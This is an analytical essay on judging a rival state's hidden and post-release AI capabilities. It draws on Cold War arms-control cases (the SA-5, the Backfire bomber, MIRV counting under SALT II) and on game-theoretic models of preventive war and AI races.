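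Worst-case fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these for an open-weight model. The budget Wallace and colleagues imagined is small for a government, and the work could start the day the weights are released. An analyst could repeat it every few months with whatever methods had become public. Each result would go out of date, but the analyst could see how much each round had added. Three rounds that each added less than the one before would be better evidence of a ceiling than any forecast made so far.

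An analyst assessing a closed model has to rely on chip counts and the developer's record. The record may mislead if the developer keeps its best model private, as Moonshot did with the version of K3.1 Pro that kept its security data. Chip counts are harder to fake, but they don't show how capable a model is when nobody outside the developer has used it. The upper bound is therefore closest to unknown for a closed rival, though a state can still roughly estimate the maximum number of copies of the model its rival can run.

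## Soviet weapons that could be upgraded after they were counted

American analysts in the Cold War could often count Soviet weapons precisely without knowing what each one could do. This makes the contrast between AI, which is hard to count, and planes or missiles less sharp than it sounds. US agencies argued for years over whether a Soviet air-defence missile could shoot down ballistic missiles, whether a medium-sized bomber could reach the United States, and whether certain silos held missiles with one warhead or several. In each case, they worried partly about how the Soviet Union could upgrade the weapon later. The two countries' agreements show how states can limit weapons whose full ability they cannot see.

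### An air-defence missile that might stop ballistic missiles

In the CIA's 1965 joint estimate, *NIE 11-3-65*, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was probably deploying a new long-range anti-aircraft missile in its north-west. Analysts called it the Tallinn system, after the Estonian capital, and later the SA-5. It flew faster and farther than earlier Soviet air-defence missiles. Some analysts thought it might also be able to destroy ballistic missile warheads, or might gain that ability through modification.

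The only Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that the agencies knew of surrounded Moscow. By October 1968 they counted some 60 SA-5 air-defence complexes, and they expected about 100 to be working by 1973. If the SA-5 could also stop ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union would have had a missile defence over much of the country, but satellite photographs would have shown only air-defence sites.

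The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1968), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, judged it unlikely that the SA-5 could already stop ballistic missiles or that the Soviet Union would modify it to do so. But the agencies could not exclude a present ability on the evidence they had, and the intelligence chiefs of the US Army and Air Force recorded separate views in a footnote. The agencies also wrote that Soviet commanders generally deployed a system early, with the technology available, and improved it while deployment continued, which made the question harder to settle. AI developers release and improve their models in much the same way.

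More information did not end the argument about upgrades to Soviet surface-to-air missiles (SAMs). The CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* traces the "SAM upgrade issue" to the 1965 estimate. It notes that in a similar dispute about long-range missiles, more data had created more room for different interpretations.

### How the doubt bore on multiple warheads

The United States acted before it had an answer about the SA-5. In the 1960s it developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), partly as insurance against larger Soviet defences than it could see. A missile can carry several of these warheads, each aimed at a different target, which lets an attacker overwhelm a missile defence by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each of which destroys one warhead. If 100 missiles arrive with one warhead each,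 none gets through. If the same missiles carry three each, 200 warheads get through.

*Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret memorandum, summarises an American colonel's argument that the United States had little need for more information about Soviet missile defences, because it had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater defence than the intelligence agencies expected. Wood made an exception for a few Soviet moves that could still matter, including giving the Tallinn system an ABM capability.

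This is an example of both Jervis's margin of safety and the security dilemma, because the warheads that reassured Washington threatened Moscow. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the United States wanted freedom to develop MIRVs and the Soviet Union wanted to ban them (Croker, 1980, *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*). The 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs. By June 1979 the Soviet Union had declared 608 land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs. It might well have built these missiles anyway, but the United States had passed up a chance to explore a ban, partly because it expected defences that mostly did not appear.

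### Banning the upgrade and the test

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only a few small areas against ballistic missiles. Either side could have evaded those limits by quietly converting its ordinary air defences. In Article VI, which Russian Life (2012) reproduces, both sides therefore promised not to give missiles, launchers or radars outside a permitted ABM system the ability to counter ballistic missiles, and not to "test them in an ABM mode".

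The ban on the ability to intercept ballistic missiles covered what the United States feared, but satellite photographs could not show whether a missile had that ability. The ban on testing was easier to check, because the other side's radars and listening posts can follow a test against a ballistic missile. It also reinforced the first ban. The Soviet Union could perhaps have modified the SA-5 in secret, but without a test it could not have been confident that the modification worked, and generals are unlikely to rely on an interceptor for their country's survival if it has never been tried against a warhead.

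The treaty also made it risky to test the SA-5 in an ABM role. Article II, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, counts missiles "of a type tested in an ABM mode" as ABM interceptors. Testing a single SA-5 this way could therefore have reclassified every SA-5 in the country as an ABM interceptor, and most of them were in places where the treaty allowed no ABM missiles.

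These rules affected even legitimate improvements. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, also published by the Office of the Historian, US agencies wrote that if the Soviet Union improved its existing air-defence missiles to counter new American weapons, it would have to avoid the appearance of an ABM upgrade.

### A bomber whose range depended on how it flew

In August 1969, an American satellite photographed a new swing-wing bomber at a factory in Kazan. NATO named it Backfire. If it could fly to the United States, it would count as a heavy bomber in the arms talks and use up part of the Soviet allowance. Otherwise, the Soviet Union could build as many as it liked.

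The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes how analysts estimated its range:

1. They measured the aircraft in satellite photographs, some of which showed details smaller than 30 centimetres.
2. They calculated how much space inside could hold fuel.
3. They assumed a fuel efficiency for the engines.
4. They assumed a flight profile, meaning the speed and height of each part of the journey.

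The last two steps left a lot of room for disagreement. A bomber flies farthest when it cruises high and below the speed of sound, and much less far when it flies low to avoid radar or makes a supersonic dash near the target. The Backfire's shape suggested that its designers had the shorter, more dangerous missions in mind, but the US Air Force assumed it would fly the long, subsonic cruise.

| Estimate | Range without refuelling, in kilometres |
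|---|---|
| Early US analysis, in Croker | 8,800–9,600 |
| US Air Force, 1976 | 10,000 |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 6,500–7,700 |
| Actual range, known after the Cold War | About 6,800 |

The Air Force's figure was nearly 50% higher than the true one. Several organisations, including two aircraft manufacturers and the Royal Air Force, had earlier produced higher figures than the CIA's. But according to the CIA, they had all started from the same unvalidated assumptions about fuel space, engines and aerodynamics, so their agreement was weak evidence. A naval intelligence officer wrote in August 1976 that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

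Knowing the Backfire's exact range would not have settled whether it threatened the United States. The SALT II treaty of 1979 puts the shortest distance between the north-western Soviet Union and the north-eastern United States at 5,500 kilometres. Every estimate in the table would allow a one-way flight over that distance, but none would allow a return flight without refuelling. Senator Henry Jackson wanted to count about 50 Backfires because their crews could in theory fly suicide missions. Refuelling in the air would have let the crews return. All the Backfires that analysts had seen by 1976 carried refuelling probes, but the Soviet Union had few tankers and was not building many more. American negotiators also had a reason to avoid the subject of refuelling, since US bombers depended heavily on tankers that Washington wanted to keep out of the talks.

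Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked Leonid Brezhnev's delegation which flight profile the Soviet figure for the aircraft's range assumed, and what the range would be at high altitude and subsonic speed. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, he reports that a Soviet general only repeated that the "maximum operational" radius was 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. A radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, so this implies a range of less than 5,000 kilometres. The figure may have been honest for a mission with a supersonic dash, but the Americans could not tell without the profile. Similarly, nobody can properly interpret a model's benchmark score without knowing its token budget.

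The negotiators of SALT II avoided this problem for cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft, by defining range as the greatest distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode before it ran out of fuel. AISI's proposed "minimum informative budget" for AI tests has a similar purpose, but a token budget, unlike a missile's fuel tank, doesn't set a natural end to the measurement.

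Outsiders could also use fuel space to check the military's figure. In the late 1970s Bill Sweetman, a British aviation journalist, and a colleague worked from a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. They reasoned that the thin outer wings held little fuel, and that tanks too far forward would upset the aircraft's balance. They estimated that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel, and a fact sheet from the bomber's designers later gave 54. No comparable calculation exists for an AI model. Engineers can easily measure the size of its weights, but they cannot work out from that how well the model will hack after more training.

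### Upgrades, and the promises of 1979

Croker reports that the US Defense Department also saw considerable potential for upgrading the Backfire. Extra fuel tanks would have been quick and easy to add, while better engines or a longer fuselage would have taken more work.

In their December 1976 estimate, quoted in The Space Review, the agencies disagreed about what this possibility meant. Most thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly upgrade its Backfires or build suitable tankers before assigning many of the bombers to attack the United States, so they saw the absence of these preparations as evidence about Soviet plans. The Defense Intelligence Agency and three other bodies, including Air Force intelligence, replied that the bomber was already a threat because the Soviet Union could use its existing range whenever it chose. The Air Force also expected part of the fleet to have American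 targets.

Both sides had a reasonable case, but photographs of airfields eventually supported the CIA's. The Soviet Union based its Backfires for attacks on Europe and on ships, and its tanker fleet stayed small. Analysts needed years to learn this, even though they could watch runways. They can't watch a rival's use of a model in the same way.

The two governments settled the matter with a promise outside the treaty's main text. On June 16, 1979, Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written statement, which appears in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). In the statement, the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to enable it to strike the United States, either by increasing its radius or by other means such as refuelling in flight. It also promised not to raise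 the production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was signing on the basis of these commitments.

US photo analysts could count new Backfires almost exactly by comparing summer images of the factory and the airfields where the bombers were based, so they could check the production promise. The CIA's *Backfire Production From 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) reports 122 new bombers in the four years after the promise, an average of 30.5 a year, and never more than 31 in a year. The production limit was useful even to someone who doubted the range estimate, because it capped the number of bombers that could perform better than expected.

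Worst-case forecasts of Backfire numbers were also far off. Team B, a panel of outside experts that the US government set up in 1976 to challenge the CIA's estimates, predicted 500 Backfires by 1984. The Space Review puts the actual number at 235, and the photo analysts listed 253 built by mid-1983, both about half the forecast.

The Soviet negotiators may not have known the answer either. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a former Soviet official recalled asking why diplomats could not visit an airfield to see the bombers they were negotiating about. The aircraft was top secret, and the official had seen it only in a photograph in an American magazine.

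### Counting warheads that satellites could not see

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads the missile carries. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that this was partly why the 1972 agreement limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads. In SALT II, the negotiators also tried to limit missiles with MIRVs, which meant agreeing on how to count them.

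They based the count on tests. When a missile releases several warheads in flight, each on its own course, the other side can track them and intercept the missile's telemetry, the radio signals it sends to its engineers. The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), counts missiles and launchers by type. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. If a launcher had ever held or fired a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted too, except those used only for testing and training.

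The hardest case was two missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaisk. Iklé told Kissinger in 1976, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, that they had 180 launchers, all of the type Americans associated with the SS-19, a missile with MIRVs. Intelligence indicated that some launchers held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation said that more than half held SS-11s, and wanted to treat the two fields as a special case.

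*Memorandum of Conversation*, the Office of the Historian's record of a meeting in September 1977, shows how the dispute ended. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Carter that the question was "artificially contrived", because American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. He then agreed to count all the launchers in both fields anyway, toward a limit of 820 land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs. In return, the Soviet side expected no separate limit on how many of its largest missiles could carry MIRVs.

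If more than half of the 180 launchers held older missiles, the concession meant that at least 91 were wrongly counted as holding missiles with MIRVs, taking up 11% of the 820 allowed. Gromyko called the decision painful. The Soviet Union made the concession because it could not, or would not, prove to the Americans' satisfaction which launchers held which missiles. The treaty put the burden of proof on the owner in future. Any launcher built or substantially changed after the treaty took effect had to be recognizable from the outside as being for missiles with MIRVs or not.

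The treaty left an aircraft out of the heavy bomber count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites, and not just different paint, that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of a type that also served as a heavy bomber, and it had six months from the treaty's start to give them such features.

### Closing off later improvements

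A rule that counted only past tests would have encouraged both sides to test their missiles with more warheads. SALT II therefore barred them from testing or deploying any existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had carried in a test by May 1, 1979. By then, the Soviet RS-20 (which Americans called the SS-18) had been tested with ten and the American Minuteman III with seven. The Minuteman III had never been deployed with more than three, so the United States also promised not to test or deploy it with more than that.

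The negotiators anticipated several ways around the freeze:

- A missile might go through the motions of releasing extra warheads without letting any go. The treaty counted each such manoeuvre towards the limit.
- A missile might fly with one small warhead and leave room for more. If a land-based missile of an existing type had a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, the total weight that it could send towards its targets.
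- A country might call a new missile an old one. A missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from existing types, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. Each side could have one new type.
- An intermediate-range missile might become an intercontinental one. The Soviet SS-20 seemed to share parts with the longer-range SS-16, and Americans feared they could not tell the two apart once deployed. The treaty banned the SS-16 altogether, including production of its third stage.

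Both governments knew that tests did not reveal everything, because a country could combine separately tested parts into a weapon it had never tested as a whole. Carter pointed out to Gromyko that a country could test a new missile and then fit it with MIRVs already tested on another. Gromyko raised a similar worry that the United States could mass-produce cruise missiles for launch from ships or the ground after testing them only from aircraft.

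The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Both countries said they would observe it, but in 1986 President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the treaty would no longer guide US decisions. The later START I treaty, reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, still attributed abilities to whole types of weapon, counting every missile of an existing type as carrying an agreed number of warheads.

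### Where the method works for software

Arms negotiators counted each weapon as having the greatest ability its type had shown. They banned the tests that would prove an upgrade, and asked for visible differences where one side wanted a lower count.

Analysts can apply the counting rule to open-weight models without a treaty, by treating every holder of a base model as able to reach the best result anyone has obtained from it. From January 2025, a copy of DeepSeek's V3 base would have counted as an R1. On Moonshot's own hacking test, a copy of Kimi K3 would count as solving 81% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro's score, instead of its own 33%. This would overestimate most holders, who lack the chips or the skill to repeat the training, much as the Derazhnya rule overcounted silos. A government worried about a well-funded rival state could probably accept that error.

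The number of warheads attributed to a missile could serve as a ceiling, because the treaty froze it and the missile's throw-weight limited it physically. A base model's best score is not a ceiling, because it can rise whenever someone publishes a better method. The developer of a closed model can also keep the current record private.

A ban on tests would work less well for AI than for missiles. Missile engineers had to fly an upgrade to gain confidence in it, and the other side learned from the flight too. AI engineers can run a simulated cyberattack on ordinary servers inside a building for less than $100, repeat it a thousand times, and know how reliable their upgraded model is before any rival knows that it exists. Fine-tuning is also hard to spot, because satellites cannot distinguish it from a data centre's ordinary work. Defenders might still detect a violation if the model were tested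 against another country's real networks.

AI developers routinely test parts separately, the practice that worried both Carter and Gromyko. The scaffold that its developers evolved with GPT-5.4 worked on Qwen models without changes. A state could test a scaffold on a public model, improve its private model separately, and combine the two when it needed them.

Anyone can compare two files of open weights and see that they differ, but the comparison does not show what either model can do. Moonshot's removal of security data from K3.1 Pro's training comes closest to a functional difference, but others could reverse it with further training. Removing a bomber's refuelling probe is also reversible, but Soviet mechanics would have had to refit hundreds of aircraft and the air force would have needed tankers, all of which satellites could have seen. Copying a retrained model costs almost nothing,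 and satellites cannot see it happen.

The Backfire production limit suggests that limiting chips and data centres would be a more practical approach for AI. Like the bomber limit, this would cap quantity but leave quality uncertain. It would need updating as chips get faster, whereas a limit of 30 Backfires a year meant much the same in 1983 as in 1979.

Governments could go further and let inspectors see records of AI training and testing, as a counterpart to missile telemetry. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless that impeded verification of the treaty. Americans at a listening post could at least detect that a Soviet missile was sending signals they couldn't read, whereas an inspector reading a data centre's logs has no such warning that a training run is missing.

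## What theories of war and arms races predict when a rival's strength is hidden

A rival can train or test an AI model without leaving a visible trace, so a state often has to act while part of the rival's strength is hidden. Under the argument for assuming the worst, the state should treat the rival's model as having no known limit. Political scientists have developed mathematical theories of how states act under this uncertainty, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and the results don't simply support that advice. In these theories, hidden strength can cause a war, but it can also leave two states at peace while one of them arms, and in some arms races it makes both states more careful.

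### Arming in secret and striking without proof

In the older theory of preventive war, a state that is growing stronger would like to promise its rival that it won't exploit its strength later. Both know that nobody can enforce that promise once the balance has shifted, so the rival may attack while it still can.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons, which another state can deter. Because weapons take time to build, a state that sees its rival start can attack before they are ready, and a rival that expects this will not start. If everyone can see military investment, the model predicts peace, no matter how large the possible shift in power. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, applies this to a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide. Such a fleet would be easy to see and would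 take decades to benefit China, so the United States would be well placed to deter it.

War becomes possible when a state can hide its investment in arms. The simplest version of the model has two states, a target that might arm and a stronger deterrer that might attack it. They divide something worth 1 in each of two periods.

1. The target decides, out of sight, whether to arm at a cost of k.
2. If the target has armed, the deterrer finds out with probability p. If the target has not armed, the deterrer sees nothing.
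3. The deterrer either attacks or offers the target a share.
4. In the next period the new weapons are ready, unless the deterrer attacked, and the target can demand a larger share.

Arming does not pay if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

Here w(0) is the target's expected payoff from war without the new weapons, and w(1) is its expected payoff with them. In peacetime the deterrer has to offer the target at least what it could expect from war, so w(1) − w(0) is also the improvement in the target's share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period. The left side is the present value of the gain from arming, and k is the cost of arming.

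When arming does pay, the outcome depends on two more comparisons. Let c be what the deterrer gives up by fighting now instead of making a peaceful offer. If the gain δ[w(1) − w(0)] is no larger than c, war costs more than it prevents, so the target arms and the deterrer puts up with it. If the gain is larger than c, the deterrer would attack if it had proof, and the target has to consider its chance of being caught. It stays unarmed if

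(1 − p) × δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

because it keeps the gain only when the deterrer misses the programme.

Suppose that w(0) is 0.2, w(1) is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, so the gain is 0.45. Let arming cost 0.1 and war cost the deterrer 0.3. The target stays unarmed if the deterrer would detect at least 78% of attempts. Below that level neither state can settle on one course. If the target never armed, the deterrer would relax, and arming would pay. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, and arming would be pointless. Each state therefore has to be unpredictable, and the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix give the following probabilities for these invented numbers:

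| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against an unarmed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 78% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 73% | 15% |
| 70% | 87% | 71% | 5% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection barely lowers the chance of war until detection crosses the threshold, above which war does not occur. The target also arms more often as detection improves from 0% to 70%. The better detection is, the more finding nothing reassures the deterrer, so the target can take more risks before the deterrer prefers to strike.

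In this model, a deterrer weighs probabilities even when it strikes without proof. If it sees no sign of a programme, it attacks only if the chance that the target is arming, multiplied by the 0.45 at stake, is at least the 0.3 it would lose by going to war, so the chance has to be at least two in three. A 1% chance would justify war only if the harm from a successful programme were at least 100 times the harm from the war.

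### Iraq in 2003

The article's main case is the American invasion of Iraq. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), part of an online debate about the article, argues that the United States attacked mainly to stop a suspected nuclear weapons programme. Washington expected to defeat Iraq easily, as it had in 1991, and expected a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein to be far harder to deter. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then reduced its confidence that intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their results were ambiguous. After the invasion, Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

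The model can also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea's conventional forces could do terrible damage to the United States and its allies, so a preventive war there would have done them far more harm than one against Iraq.

David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed with much of this but had three objections. First, Saddam had strong reasons to prove that he had no weapons programme, but he obscured this for years, probably to keep Iran and his opponents at home uncertain. Second, the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, so its problem was a mistaken belief, not uncertainty. Third, it failed to account for the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it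 out or be sure of catching a future attempt. In their view, the misperceptions Lake described were real, but the war could have happened without them.

William Spaniel, a political scientist who uses the same kind of theory, disagreed. By February 2003 there were 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, and Saddam had begun to cooperate. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later wrote that Iraqi officials had become almost frantic in handing over material. Spaniel argued that if poor information had caused the war, the United States would have gone back to negotiating then. Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous until the war began, and that he wrote his memoir with hindsight. A writer in Washington Monthly added that the plan from the outset was to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy, which a theory about weapons does not obviously explain.

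Lake's point about costs seems the most damaging. If a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been 100 times as costly as the war, a 1% chance of a programme would have justified invading. If the war's true cost was ten times what officials assumed, the chance would have had to be 10%. Misjudging the cost of a war can therefore matter as much as misjudging the rival.

The administration may not have made even that calculation. Debs and Monteiro describe the invasion as the prime example of the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which holds that the United States should respond to an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain. This worst-case rule ignores what the response costs. Debs and Monteiro show that attacking a state that isn't arming can be rational, but their model does not support treating a 1% chance as a certainty.

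### When the gain takes effect at once

Improvements to an AI model after its release differ from a nuclear programme in ways that change the model's predictions.

Capability gains after release are cheap. DeepSeek's final training runs for R1 cost under $300,000, and anyone can download a good scaffold for free. In the example above, the deterrer had to catch 78% of attempts because arming cost 0.1. If arming cost 0.001, it would have to catch 99.8%, and no government can see that share of the fine-tuning runs in another country.

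They are also fast, which matters more. The threat of attack works because the attack can come between the decision to arm and the day the weapons are ready. Fine-tuning R1 took days or weeks, which left a small gap. A larger token budget takes effect when someone changes a setting, and a new scaffold when someone installs it. Even perfect detection would not help the deterrer, because the warning would arrive with the new ability or after it. For this purpose p is zero, so the deterrer's threat drops out and the condition for staying unarmed is again δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k. The rival will make any improvement that is worth more than it costs.

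The deterrer will not necessarily strike first to be safe. The model makes preventive war attractive only if the losses from war are small compared with the shift in power, and a war between nuclear-armed states would cause large losses. Nobody has shown that a better scaffold changes the likely outcome of a war nearly as much as a nuclear weapon does. For rivals such as the United States and China, as for North Korea, the model therefore predicts that one side will improve its weapons and the other will not attack.

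A strike would also achieve little. In a longer version of the game, a war prevents the target from arming for some number of further periods, so the deterrer can spread the war's losses over that time. With δ at 0.9, a war that stops only the current attempt has to be about seven times as worthwhile as one that also prevents arming for the next ten periods. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips the rival needs for training, but copies of the weights and the scaffold would survive elsewhere. Debs and Monteiro find that states are more likely to attack unarmed targets when preventive wars are more effective, so the ease of copying software probably makes an attack less likely here.

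The prediction is less comforting if the deterrer has options less damaging to itself than war, such as sabotaging a training run or cutting off a supplier. These options bring back the conditions in which a state acts on suspicion, and some of its targets will have done nothing. They may also work better against slow, visible investments. A new data centre takes a long time to build and shows up in satellite images, so it resembles Kocher's navy much more than a scaffold does.

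Spaniel's argument about inspections supports the same conclusion. Inspectors in Iraq could not prove that there was no programme, but they could make the cheapest sites unusable and so raise the cost of a secret programme. In the model, they raise both k and p. Limits on chips might do the same for large training runs, but they would have almost no effect on scaffolds, which take very little computing power to write.

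Spaniel also notes that a state can persuade its rival not to arm, even when it cannot see whether the rival arms, by offering nearly as much as the rival would get by arming. The bargain is worthwhile for both because it saves the cost of arming, k. When k is very small, there is little saving to share, so this approach is unpromising for cheap improvements too.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

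Most AI competition is a race rather than a prelude to invasion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each state has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is x − s, because careful work slows it down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its technology has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

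A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. When η = 1, a safe win by the rival is worth no more to the state than a disaster.

The better performer does not always win. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead is worth. The chance that a state wins is

e^(m × own performance) / (e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance))

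With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness (m) is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field, when luck matters a lot, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

They compare three cases. In the unknown case, neither state knows even its own capability. In the private case, each state knows only its own. In the public case, each state knows its own and its rival's.

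The public case is simplest when m is so high that the better performer always wins. The leader then uses its whole lead to increase safety. If η is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.9 or more, it can choose complete safety and still win. If it is ahead by 0.45, it can choose a safety level of only 0.5, because the laggard will cut its own safety to 0.05 to try to overtake it. If the lead is 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Learning each other's true capability therefore reduces the danger when states are far apart, but is very dangerous when they are close.

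When each state knows only its own strength, it can't react to the gap between itself and its rival, so it bases its decisions on its own strength alone. A strong state assumes it is probably ahead and takes care, while a weak one assumes it is behind and takes risks. Disaster is therefore most likely when both are weak.

For the extreme case in which the better performer always wins, the published formulas give these chances of disaster with η at 0.9:

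| Range of possible capabilities | Neither state knows even its own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 1.9 | 0% | 33% | 40% |

So even in this simple setting, whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the numbers. It also depends on decisiveness, m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information is riskier than public information when m is below 6, and less risky when m is above 6. The unknown case is never riskier than the private one, because a state that doesn't know whether its own efforts will be worthwhile has little reason to cut corners.

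Their historical examples fit the theory loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The gap was large and the true figures were secret, so the side that thought it was behind took risks it would not have taken with better information. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shows the opposite effect, because a public demonstration by a close rival made the United States speed up its satellite programme. The researchers chose these examples to suit the model, and a failed satellite launch posed little danger to the whole world.

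Estimates of the American lead in AI vary by source, but those of a few months suggest that the two countries are fairly close. The work also increasingly consists of improving existing methods, which suggests high decisiveness. If both are true, exact knowledge of a rival's strength might make the race worse, and some uncertainty about later gains might help slightly. If the race is less decisive than it looks, or one side is much further ahead than the other thinks, the uncertainty does harm. Overestimating a rival's later gains could lead to the kind of mistake the US Air Force made in 1957.

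Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out two features of AI that matter here. Capabilities stay fixed during the race, so a measurement never goes out of date. Every state also knows μ, the highest capability its rival could have. Even in the unknown case, states know the range of possible capabilities but not where they fall within it. The model is therefore of little use for predicting how states respond to a rival with an unknown upper bound, and it does not prove that such a rival makes them either calmer or more reckless.

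They also allow for the loser causing a disaster, which is realistic for AI, since a company that comes second still runs its model. The race then becomes more dangerous in all three cases, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so is less cautious.

### Where the moratorium claim comes from

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) raises the idea that not knowing a rival's strength can help states stop racing. The paper examines when a pause on superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant work, would serve a state's own interests. In its model, each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. A safe win has a value of 1, and losing control of the technology brings a loss of C, which is greater than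 1.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser of the race gets nothing. When σ, the parameter for technological uncertainty, is 0.1, a pause by both states is stable if C is at least 1.6, and a state would pause even while its rival raced if C were at least 8.9. When σ is 0.2, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. More uncertainty makes pausing attractive at a much lower estimate of the danger, because skipping safety measures is less likely to win the race.

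Both states in the model know exactly how far apart they are, so σ does not measure uncertainty about the rival. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and in the equations it controls how reliably the stronger side wins. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness parameter m in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10, and 0.2 to 5. The moratorium result therefore restates the earlier finding that less decisive races are safer.

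In their list of possible extensions, Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be stable in more situations if states were less certain which of them is ahead and by how much. They have not modelled this. They base the conjecture on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that the danger rises as competing AI teams learn more about each other.

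That earlier result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption and found that the result reverses when luck matters enough. In their plotted example, it reverses at an m of 6, which corresponds to a σ between the two values that Roussel and colleagues use. If the findings carry over, hiding the states' relative strength would help a moratorium at a σ of 0.1 and hurt it at 0.2. They may not carry over exactly, since one model lets states choose any level of safety and the other offers only two options.

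Uncertainty about a rival's strength may make a state more willing to agree to a pause, but it also makes the pause harder to check, because a state that can't tell how good its rival's model is today will struggle to notice that the model has improved. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could make a moratorium impractical even if both states would benefit from it.

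### Expected loss and the worst case

In all these models, a state weighs outcomes by how likely they are. The advice to assume the worst follows a different rule. A worked example shows how much the two rules can differ.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government is worried about how much better a rival's model will become at hacking over the next year. It can do nothing, spend 10 on securing its most important networks, or spend 35 on a crash programme that would protect it against any improvement it considers possible. It thinks there is a 30% chance of little improvement, a 50% chance of a moderate one and a 20% chance of a large one. The table gives the total loss in each case, including the money spent.

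| Choice | Little improvement | Moderate improvement | Large improvement | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Secure key networks | 10 | 12 | 40 | 17 | 40 |
| Crash programme | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For securing key networks, that is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 40, or 17. A government that minimises its expected loss secures its key networks, while one that minimises its worst-case loss runs the crash programme, whose expected loss is more than twice as high. The crash programme would become the better choice on expected loss only if the chance of a large improvement rose from 20% to about 83%, with the other two probabilities staying in the same ratio.

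The worst-case rule gives the same answer whether the large improvement has a probability of 20% or 0.02%, which is convenient when nobody knows the probabilities. But it still requires a list of possible outcomes, and the answer depends on which outcomes are included.

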